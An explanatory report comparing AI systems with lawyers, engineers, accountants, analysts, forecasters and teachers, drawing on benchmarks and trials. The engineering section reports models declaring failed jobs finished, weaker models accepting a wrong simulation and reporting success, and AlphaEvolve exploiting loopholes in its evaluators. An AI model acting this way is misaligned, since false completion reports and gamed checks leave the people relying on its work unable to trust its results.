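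This limits the forecast less than it might seem to, because most lawyers aren't judges. Clients usually care whether a contract prevents trouble, whether they win, how long the work takes and what it costs. In the September 2025 drafting study, only 6% of the 72 legal professionals surveyed required perfect accuracy before using AI. On *Legal Research Bench*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max passes 55.3% of the time, and each question takes about five minutes and costs 59 cents. Many people who can't afford a lawyer would find that useful. But if almost half the answers are incomplete, someone who can't tell which ones may run into problems later by relying on them.

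The case for saying that AI is already better varies from task to task:

| Work | AI compared with lawyers, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research | Better on short questions; no human scores on the hardest tests |
| Document review | Probably better at summaries and finding information; unproven on redlining and whole assignments |
| Drafting | About equal on routine contracts in 2025, and much faster; weaker on commercial judgement |
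| Prediction | Better in one old contest about one court; too little recent evidence |
| Advice | Better at short written explanations; untested with real clients |
| Advocacy | No good comparison |

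## Can AI design and engineer better than engineers?

In software, AI can already do many tasks that take a skilled engineer hours. In physical engineering, it has improved some designs by more than a commercial optimisation program could, but almost nobody has compared it with engineers. The main exception is chip layout, where researchers have argued for years about whether Google's system beat human experts.

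Engineers usually establish what a product has to do, choose a concept, analyse whether it could work, simulate it in detail, build and test it, and sign off the final design. If any step goes badly, they may go back to an earlier one. AI is strongest in the middle of this process, when someone has already written down the requirements and a program can check the result.

### From requirements to a first design

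Benchmarks mostly skip the first step of design, working out the requirements, because they give the model a complete list. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks from nine fields. A typical control problem is to keep a stirred tank at the right temperature. Many different controllers would work, so the researchers simulate the model's design rather than compare it with a single correct answer. They check, for example, how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots.

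The best model, OpenAI's o3, met all the requirements in 34% of its attempts. It passed 63% of the time in robotics, 35% in control, 31% in structures and 24% in mechanical systems. No model passed any of the five tasks on analogue circuits. The researchers examined the failures of three models. Most errors came from missing engineering knowledge or broken constraints, and under 10% came from arithmetic.

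Those scores are for first attempts, while engineers normally revise a design after simulating it. When Guo and colleagues gave o3 its simulation results and let it try again, it passed nearly 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. Feedback didn't help with the analogue circuits. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

Newer tests require agents to use engineering software. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tests computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers build a part as an adjustable digital model. In September 2026 the best system, running Claude Opus 5.5, scored 61% overall and 85% on the 40 tasks that required rebuilding a part from a drawing. If all 100 tasks count equally, it scored only about 45% on the 60 described in words. A drawing already fixes the part's shape, so this gap suggests that models are better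 at copying a design than at coming up with one. The benchmark measures how closely the part matches the specification but does not test whether it would survive in use.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in 26 engineering programs. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 44.7 out of 100. The models scored zero in 73% of runs where they were asked to improve a design under constraints, for instance by making a part lighter. They did even worse when they had to pass a design through several programs in a set order, succeeding in 6 of 168 runs.

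Four of those tasks also had a version in which the model could choose its own software and only the final design counted. The models failed all 28 runs of the original version but succeeded in 13 of 28 when free to choose. They can reach some engineering goals using their own methods, but an engineering firm may also need the intermediate files because other people work from them. The models checked their work poorly, and about three-quarters of Claude Opus 5's failed runs ended with the model declaring the job finished.

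The main results of EngDesign and EngiWorld don't include scores for engineers. *CADWorld* (2026), another CAD benchmark, used recordings of experts to build its tasks but not to measure human performance. Every EngDesign task comes with a reference design that meets all the requirements, so all the tasks can be solved. Nobody has published how often a practising engineer would succeed in the same time. An engineer who had never used most of EngiWorld's 26 programs might not score very well either.

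### Simulating and improving a stent

Models do better when they can start from a working design and see how each change performs. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. When a balloon expands the stent, the metal strains most at the stent's 60 bends and may crack there.

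The model could set about 1,650 values in the CAD file and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It had to reduce the strain in the stent's bends without using more metal, narrowing the opening or making the stent shorten more as it expanded. It cut the strain measure by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, a commercial optimisation program, cut it by 10% with the same number of simulations and then stopped improving. Tosca makes small changes to a part's surface, whereas the model changed the stent's proportions, for example by making its straight sections a fifth longer.

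The model used the strain figures it was given rather than simply recalling a better stent from its training data. When the researchers secretly swapped the figures between similar bends, it predicted the highest strains where the false figures put them, and in later rounds its changes no longer targeted the bends that were really under the most strain.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can do the analysis and redesign of a physical part. But no engineer attempted the same task, and the original stent was a published research design, not a leading commercial product. Starostina and colleagues think an expert might get much better results from Tosca by changing its settings. People wrote the simulation and decided which dimensions the model could change. When language models had to set up a simpler simulation themselves, the weakest sometimes accepted a simulation that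 measured the wrong thing and reported success.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Software is further ahead because a computer can test it quickly and cheaply. In METR's tests, the best models already complete most software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Cheap tests also make it possible to search through thousands of candidate designs, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does:

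1. A person describes the goal and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and gives them to a language model.
3. The language model rewrites parts of them to produce new candidates.
4. The evaluator runs each candidate and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best candidates that work correctly, along with some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea, and returns to step 2.

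Most of the language model's ideas can fail, as long as the evaluator picks out the few that work. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that themselves search for a solution. One slow call to the language model can then lead to a fast search through millions of possibilities, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

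AlphaEvolve has improved systems that skilled engineers had already worked on for years. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year and freed up 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip. Engineers accepted this change only after verifying that the circuit still worked correctly. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was a regular tool in designing these chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had also found better rules for managing fast-access memory in two days, work that had previously taken people months.

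The method works only if the score measures what people want. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, if an evaluator checks whether a quantity is positive at only certain points, a candidate can pass even if the quantity isn't positive between them. AlphaEvolve also did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to steer it towards valid solutions.

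This approach is harder to use in physical engineering because testing takes longer. Testing 1,000 candidates one after another takes less than three hours if each test takes ten seconds. With the two-hour stent simulation, it would take 83 days. A more realistic simulation took up to 39 hours, so 1,000 of those could take nearly four and a half years. Companies can run simulations in parallel, but they have to pay for the computers and software licences.

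### A bracket with no room for the spanner

A simple bracket shows how a design can get an excellent score and still be useless. Suppose a steel arm sticks out 100 mm from a wall plate and carries a load of 1,000 newtons at its end, about the weight of a 100 kg person. If the arm has width w and depth d, the greatest bending stress is

σ = 6FL / (w × d²)

where F is the load and L is the arm's length. With a stress limit of 150 newtons per square millimetre, w × d² must be at least 4,000 mm³. The arm's mass is proportional to w × d, which at the stress limit equals 4,000/d, so a deeper arm is lighter. An engineer chooses a depth of 10 mm. An optimiser that may go up to 20 mm chooses 20.

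The bolt that holds the plate to the wall is under the arm, with its centre 30 mm below the arm's top edge. A spanner needs about 15 mm of space above that centre.

| Design | Depth | Width | Mass | Space above bolt centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's | 10 mm | 40 mm | 314 g | 20 mm |
| Lightest within the stress limit | 20 mm | 10 mm | 157 g | 10 mm |
| Lightest with room for the spanner | 15 mm | 17.8 mm | 209 g | 15 mm |

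The optimiser's first bracket weighs half as much as the engineer's and meets every written requirement, but it leaves no room for a spanner to tighten the bolt. The engineer, who has fitted enough brackets to allow for a spanner by habit, may never have written that requirement down. Once someone adds it, the optimiser produces a bracket that leaves enough room and is still a third lighter than the engineer's.

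Something similar happened with the stent. A stent has to be crimped onto a balloon before it can go into a blood vessel, but the two-hour simulation left this step out to save time. Starostina and colleagues later ran one of the model's earlier designs through a more realistic simulation that included crimping. The design was still better overall, with 14% less strain in the bends and 63% less damage at the worst spot. But it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some of its bends touched when fully crimped. Slightly more of the metal had also begun to fail, because the design spread the strain more widely.

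A language model was trained on text about spanners, so it might identify the missing requirement, which an older optimiser couldn't. EngDesign can't measure how often this happens, because its reviewers made sure that every task description was complete. Finding out what a client forgot to mention is a large part of an engineer's job.

### The dispute over chip layout

Chip layout is one of the few areas of engineering where researchers have compared AI directly with human experts. When designing a chip, engineers decide where to put the large blocks, such as memory, and their choice affects the chip's speed, power use and size. Google trained its system, now called AlphaChip, to place the blocks one at a time, using reinforcement learning with a score based on estimated wire length, crowding and congestion. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that the system took under six hours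 to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every key measure.

Markov (2023), a chip-design researcher, disagreed. He drew on two other evaluations and concluded that Google's method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often as it runs.

AlphaChip's creators, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), argued in *That Chip Has Sailed* that one of the evaluations hadn't tested their method properly. They said its researchers had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and chosen older chip technology. They added that Markov had co-written the other evaluation. *Nature* reviewed the original paper again and upheld it in 2024. Google had also used AlphaChip's layouts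 in three more generations of its AI chips, with 10 layouts in the first and 25 in the third. It would have had little reason to use inferior layouts in a project worth billions of dollars.

To address these objections, the critics ran new tests for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They used Google's own pre-trained system, trained it for longer and added more modern chip technology. Human experts still produced better layouts in five of six comparisons on large designs. Simulated annealing scored better than AlphaChip in six of nine cases, and on one design it used about a twenty-fourth of the computing power. AlphaChip beat annealing on a measure of timing in six of the nine.

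Both sides could be right about the chips they tested. Google's internal version of AlphaChip was trained on the company's own designs, which outsiders can't get, and it may well beat Google's engineers on similar chips. But the public tests don't support a general claim that AlphaChip outperforms human experts. One critic quoted in Communications of the ACM asks why Google doesn't run the public benchmarks itself, which would be the easiest way to settle the question.

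### Testing and signing off

Simulations leave things out, so engineers also test physical prototypes. The two-hour stent simulation omitted the blood vessel, the folds of the balloon and small variations in manufacturing, and Starostina and colleagues did not report building the new design. EngDesign and EngiWorld also stop at simulations and digital files. AI can help plan a physical test or analyse its results, but it can't shorten a six-month corrosion test to a few hours.

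For much engineering work that affects public safety, a licensed engineer must then sign and seal the design. American rules require that engineer to be in "responsible charge" of the work. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer must be involved from conception to completion and must personally make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Glancing over a finished AI design would not be enough, and an engineer who seals a faulty design is still responsible for it even if the software made the error.

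Some regulators have written rules for AI. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) requires engineers to oversee all the data that goes into the system and to be able to reproduce its output without AI. The second requirement is reasonable for a beam calculation, which an engineer can redo by hand. An engineer could confirm that a design with 1,650 adjustable values works by repeating the simulation, but would probably never arrive at the same design independently. Read strictly, the rule would prevent engineers from using AI on the designs where it helps most.

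## Can AI outperform accountants, analysts and investors?

The best AI models now beat junior accountants at some month-end tasks and roughly match top human forecasters at short-term predictions. They make more mistakes in financial analysis. Each job has its own standard of success. An accountant's total is usually either right or wrong. An analyst can argue well for a view of a company that later proves wrong, so clients care about the argument as well as the answer. Investors have to outperform other investors, because market prices already reflect much of what other people know.

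### Accounting

AI models could pass accounting exams years ago. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional certifications after seeing ten example questions, according to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). But exams leave out much of an accountant's daily work, such as finding the right figures in a company's files and checking that they agree.

In October 2026, Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, published a comparison of accountants and AI in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). The company gave four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average. Each task was part of a month-end close, in which accountants bring a company's records up to date and check them against each other. The accountants averaged about 37%, and none of their attempts scored much above 90%.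 Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. It cost 21 cents for each item it got right, compared with $10.35 for an accountant on the median American wage.

Twelve people and four tasks make a small sample. Claude's 20 attempts show that it is consistent on those tasks, but not how well it would do on others. Mercor had simplified the tasks from a benchmark it designed to be difficult for AI models, but they still contained traps, and overlooking one number could make several later answers wrong. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one 55%, which makes the accountants' 37% less surprising. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and had never seen the company's files, whereas most accountants close the same company's books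 every month.

Mercor has a commercial interest in such tests. It sells ready-made sets of tasks for AI models, and Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in a year. Mercor gets good publicity when AI beats accountants, but it also benefits when models fail, because developers then need more of its tasks. No independent group seems to have repeated the study. In 2025 another company, Penrose, compared agents with a human accountant at closing the books, but it used older models and the books of only one real software company.

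Models do much worse on Mercor's full benchmark. Benchek and colleagues had nine models try 160 tasks eight times each. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right even once, or more than 2.6% completely right on all eight attempts. Faulty reasoning caused most of the failures the researchers examined in the three best models. By November the top score had reached 71.5% on a smaller set of 100 tasks, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books.

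AI probably beats junior accountants at self-contained tasks with clear instructions, although the evidence comes from one small study by a company with a stake in the result. AI isn't reliable enough to close a company's books without someone checking its work. We don't know how often accountants would make mistakes on the full tasks, because Mercor tested them only on the simplified ones.

### Financial analysis

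Many investment analysts take the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which have three levels. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 980 mock exam questions, and most passed every level. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at Level I and 92.0% on the written answers at Level III, while GPT-5 came first at Level II with 94.3%. The real pass mark is secret, so researchers choose their own. For Levels II and III, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) requires 60% overall and 50% in each topic, and the best models now score far above that.

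Working analysts have to find the facts that the exams supply. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) gives an AI agent two hours to answer each question using company filings, the web and a calculator. The questions are meant for an investment banking analyst in their second or third year. An answer scores zero if it misses any fact that Vals AI considers essential. By late October 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had earned 65.4% of the marks and had got 55.8% of its answers completely right. The top score was 84.8% on analysing company earnings but 34.5% on building financial models.

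Financial models are difficult partly because small errors grow. A common way to value a business whose cash flow will grow steadily is

V = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's cash flow, r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth rate. If C is $10 million, r is 8% and g is 3%, the business is worth $200 million. With g at 4%, it is worth $250 million. An agent that takes the wrong growth rate from a filing can therefore do every later step correctly and still be wrong by a quarter. In the benchmark each question has one right answer, but two good analysts may disagree about whether 3% or 4% is more realistic, and a client will want to know why.

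*BigFinanceBench* (2026) grades each step as well as the final answer. By August 2026, the leading model had earned 67.1% of the marks for its working but got only 53.4% of the final answers right, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide from the software vendor AllMind. Rogo, which created BigFinanceBench, also sells a financial research product. Neither leaderboard includes scores for human analysts.

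*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by JPMorganChase researchers, compared AI with professionals. It used 100 reports that two financial firms had written on 25 large American companies shortly before those companies' quarterly results. Four AI research agents wrote reports on the same companies. The table shows the main results for one of the firms.

| Measure | Analysts | Four AI agents |
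|---|---|---|
| Quality of report (1 = poor, 4 = excellent) | 2.84 | 2.02–2.31 |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7–24.7% |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5–18.5% |
| Error across all forecasts | 17.1% | 17.5–27.6% |
| Buy or sell advice right after three months | 64.5% | 51.4–72.7% |
| Buy or sell advice right after six months | 53.3% | 61.8–76.9% |

The analysts wrote deeper and more coherent reports. They also forecast revenue and profit much better than the agents. The two groups' overall errors look close mainly because the analysts forecast free cash flow so badly, which is the cash left after a company pays for its running costs and investments. The agents' better stock advice after six months is weak evidence of skill. The comparison included at most 50 reports from the firm, and American share prices rose strongly after April 2025, so "buy" was often right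 whatever the reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the quality of the reports and agreed with human experts in 80% of comparisons. Google's agent wrote the best of the AI reports, but AllMind notes that checkers could confirm only 69.6% of the claims in them, compared with 86.0% for OpenAI's agent.

All four agents used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the professionals outperformed the agents in this comparison, and even the newest AI models often fail at building financial models. AI is already useful for finding and summarising financial information, but nobody has shown that it writes better investment research than a good analyst.

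### Forecasting contests

Investors have to predict events, and forecasting contests test that skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the startup Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

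However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and the institute used statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares an improving AI with human performance from two years ago. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its objection is fair. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

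The forecasting website Metaculus gave people and AI systems the same 99 questions in early 2026. Its team of ten professional forecasters scored slightly better than a team of the best bots. The bots scored −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. When forecasters were compared individually, nine of the ten professionals still did better than every bot.

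In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and a contest with about fifty questions involves a lot of luck.

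AI forecasters gain most from speed and breadth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the startup Preseen, describes a Preseen system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. The author also finds that such systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

The contests together are good evidence that AI now forecasts about as well as top humans on questions that have clear answers within a few months. Investors also need to know how one event would affect another, such as what a change of government would do to bank shares. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. AI forecasts over several years are mostly untested because competent AI forecasters are too new.

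### When the model already knows the outcome

Trading firms usually test a strategy on past data, because waiting for new results takes years. This works badly with language models. If someone asks a model trained in 2025 which shares to buy in January 2023, it may remember which ones went up. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites research finding that models can recall exact past prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

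A model can seem better at forecasting than it is if it has memorized some of the outcomes it is tested on. Suppose a model correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall 52% of the time, but has memorized the outcome in one out of five past cases. On past data it will be right 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 52% = 61.6% of the time. On new data it will be right 52% of the time, and trading costs may wipe out the profit.

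Telling a model to ignore memorized outcomes isn't reliable, so researchers test for memorization instead. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model has memorized what happened to a company in a given period, and then whether that memory affects its forecast from a news headline. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training data ends. If GPT-4o does much better only in that period, its advantage may come from memory rather than reasoning. The study also builds a portfolio only from what the model has memorized about currency returns, to test whether the model's forecasts add anything beyond memory.

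Other researchers hide company names and dates, an approach described in *Agentic Trading* (2026). But a model might still identify a company from its figures, and hiding the name removes information that a real investor would use. The safest test is to record forecasts before the outcome is known, as ForecastBench does.

This problem undermines many published claims about AI trading. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites earlier work in which much of the models' advantage over the market disappeared once researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and for survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies still in business.

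### Profits, and why they shrink

The most striking evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That is equivalent to doubling the money about every two weeks. The startup FutureSearch had made 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio since June. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander also describes a founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

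Alexander believes these accounts, and if the figures are right, the Kalshi profit is too large to be ordinary luck. But none of the companies has published audited results, and all of them are selling forecasts. People whose AI lost money also have little reason to mention it.

Public tests show how hard it is to beat a market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market prices they were given, and that none had clearly done better after he corrected for the number of forecasters tested. Without that correction, about 25 out of 500 forecasters with no real advantage would seem to beat the market by luck under the usual 5% test. A system can match superforecasters by staying close to the market price, but a trader can't make money that way.

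An advantage shrinks as other people acquire it. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and an AI correctly puts the chance at 55%. The first person to use that AI makes an average profit of 15 cents per contract. But rivals with similar systems will also buy, pushing the price up to nearly 55 cents. The AI's forecast is still just as accurate, but almost no profit is left. When Alexander asked Preseen's developer whether he could repeat his Kalshi gains, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people were using similar systems. Another Preseen founder says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds, which manage money for wealthy clients and institutions, have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts.

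Investing also has a limit that better AI cannot remove. Before costs, all investors together earn exactly the market's return, so one group can beat the market only if the rest fall behind it. If AI users own 10% of all shares and beat the market by 9 percentage points, everyone else has to trail it by only 1 point. If AI users own 90%, the same lead would require everyone else to trail by 81 points, and they would soon run out of money or stop trading.

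AI can therefore help some of its users beat other investors, but never all of them at once. It may already do so for a few early users in small prediction markets. In the much larger stock market, no audited record yet shows AI beating professional fund managers over several years. If AI comes to do most of the trading, average returns will be a poor measure of its ability, because even a system that forecasts far better than any human will mostly trade against similar systems.

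## Can AI teach and write curricula better than teachers?

In a one-hour session, AI tutors now teach willing adults about as well as human tutors do. In ordinary schools and universities, where students can use or ignore a tutor for months, the results range from lower grades to gains as large as those from human tutoring (in one trial in Ghana). Researchers know much less about how well AI writes curricula, and nobody seems to have tested an AI running a class without a human teacher.

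Teaching is harder to judge than accounting or drafting because its product is a student's later ability to do something new without help, not a document.

### Why unaided tests matter

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with AI tutors at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the version that gave hints.

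When the researchers then took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version did no better than those who had practised on their own, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Both tutors would have seemed excellent if judged only by the practice work.

Students' opinions can mislead too. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on a trial with 7,200 students. They did better in supervised exams when their own instructors had designed the AI tools, but they were no more satisfied with their courses.

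*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) searched a collection of more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. In those 20, AI improved the work students did while using it, but results were mixed when they worked without it.

Researchers usually report learning gains as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. Suppose the average score on a test is 60 and the SD is 15. If tutoring raises the average to 64.5, the effect size is 4.5/15 = 0.3 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites reviews that put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 SD and the usual effect of maths practice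 software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

### Tutoring for an hour or two

The largest direct comparison of AI and human tutors, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026), took place in summer 2026. It involved 2,383 adults preparing for questions like those in the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. Each person spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They took a 27-question test before the session and another after it. Former exam writers wrote new questions for both tests, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

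People with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which amounts to between one and two more correct answers. They improved by 0.58 points less than people with human tutors (90% confidence interval −2.18 to 1.03). The researchers had decided to treat any difference under 4.09 points as equivalent, so AI and human tutoring met that standard. They also met it on the maths questions alone, but not on the verbal ones, where human tutors had the highest average. One small model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human tutors for about seven cents a session, compared with a typical human rate of $75 an hour.

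The trial had no group that practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain may have come from doing more questions. The final test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much people would remember later. The researchers had transcripts of only 135 human sessions, compared with 1,971 AI ones, so a few unusually good or bad human tutors could have affected the result.

A well-known Harvard trial found that students learned more from an AI tutor than in class. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues taught 194 physics students two lessons in consecutive weeks. Half had the first lesson from an AI tutor at home, while the others had it in class, where students work on problems in groups and an instructor gives feedback. The groups swapped for the second lesson. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024)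 reports average test scores of 4.4 after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes. It also reports that students learned about twice as much from the AI lessons, which implies a starting score of about 2.8.

But according to KQED, Kestin had given the AI the activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class. The AI delivered an expert's lesson one to one, at each student's own pace, while the instructor had to teach everyone at once. A human tutor with the same notes might also have produced better results than the class.

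Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi (2025) report a trial comparing AI with human tutors in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools and ran from May to June 2025. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others Google's LearnLM model drafted each one for a human tutor to approve or change.

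| What pupils did next | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one follow-up question right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may have been no real difference. The tutors left about three-quarters of the AI's 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in them.

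### Tutoring over a term or a year

Longer trials have mostly been less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 American middle schools over two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which included other practice software in 14 of the schools.

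Being in a chosen grade raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part for all of the second year was 0.14 SD, or about two marks on a test with an SD of 15. Khan Academy achieves roughly the same gain without an AI tutor.

Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, most hardly used it. The typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence about what happens when schools provide an AI tutor, but weak evidence about how much a pupil would learn from using one properly.

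Access to an AI tutor seems to have done harm at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add a GPT-4o study assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Among 2,379 students, final grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, though this difference could be due to chance. In the clearest comparison, between sections of the same course, grades were 0.37 SD lower. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 SD lower. If those activities counted towards the grade, missed coursework may explain some of the difference in grades.

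This result is hard to reconcile with the exam gains at 19 universities. The researchers there credit the instructors, who designed and refined the tools themselves. But Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could set the assistant to tutor rather than answer directly.

How students use the AI may matter more. About 74% of requests to Maryland's assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study a new topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test right afterwards, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who let it write for them. More diligent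 students may have been more likely to use it as a tutor, which could explain some of this difference.

For short sessions on questions with clear answers, AI tutoring is about as good as expert human tutoring. Results vary much more when schools provide an AI tutor as part of ordinary lessons. Khanmigo fell well short of the 0.3 SD gain from an average human tutoring programme, but Rori, an AI maths tutor used in schools in Ghana, produced a gain of about 0.36 SD, according to Oreopoulos and Low. Many families would have no tutor without AI, because human programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil each year, while the Khanmigo programme cost about $15.

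### Writing a curriculum

Curriculum writers decide what students should be able to do, put the topics in order, prepare lessons and exercises, and write tests. In a unit on fractions, the aim might be for students to add 1/3 and 1/4. The writer would put equivalent fractions first, prepare examples and worksheets, and finish with a test of sums the students haven't seen.

There is almost no evidence on how well AI chooses curriculum aims. Aila, an AI planning assistant from England's Oak National Academy, bases its suggested objectives on the national curriculum, which people wrote. The choice of aims also depends on values, so a test of how much algebra pupils learned can't show whether they should have studied statistics instead.

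AI has done better at choosing the order of exercises. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a five-month trial with nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning programming. All of them had the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed set of problems from easy to hard, and the other half got problems that an algorithm chose based on how each student was doing. The second group did better on the final exam. The trial didn't compare the algorithm with a good teacher, who would also adjust the work to the student.

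Most research on lesson materials measures teachers' time. Whittaker's *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools planned lessons with or without ChatGPT. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* reports that planning took 56.2 minutes a week with ChatGPT and 81.5 without, a saving of 31%. Experts who didn't know which materials came from which group saw no difference in quality. But NFER's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* notes that teachers mostly used ChatGPT for one or two activities, such as a quiz, rather than for whole lessons.

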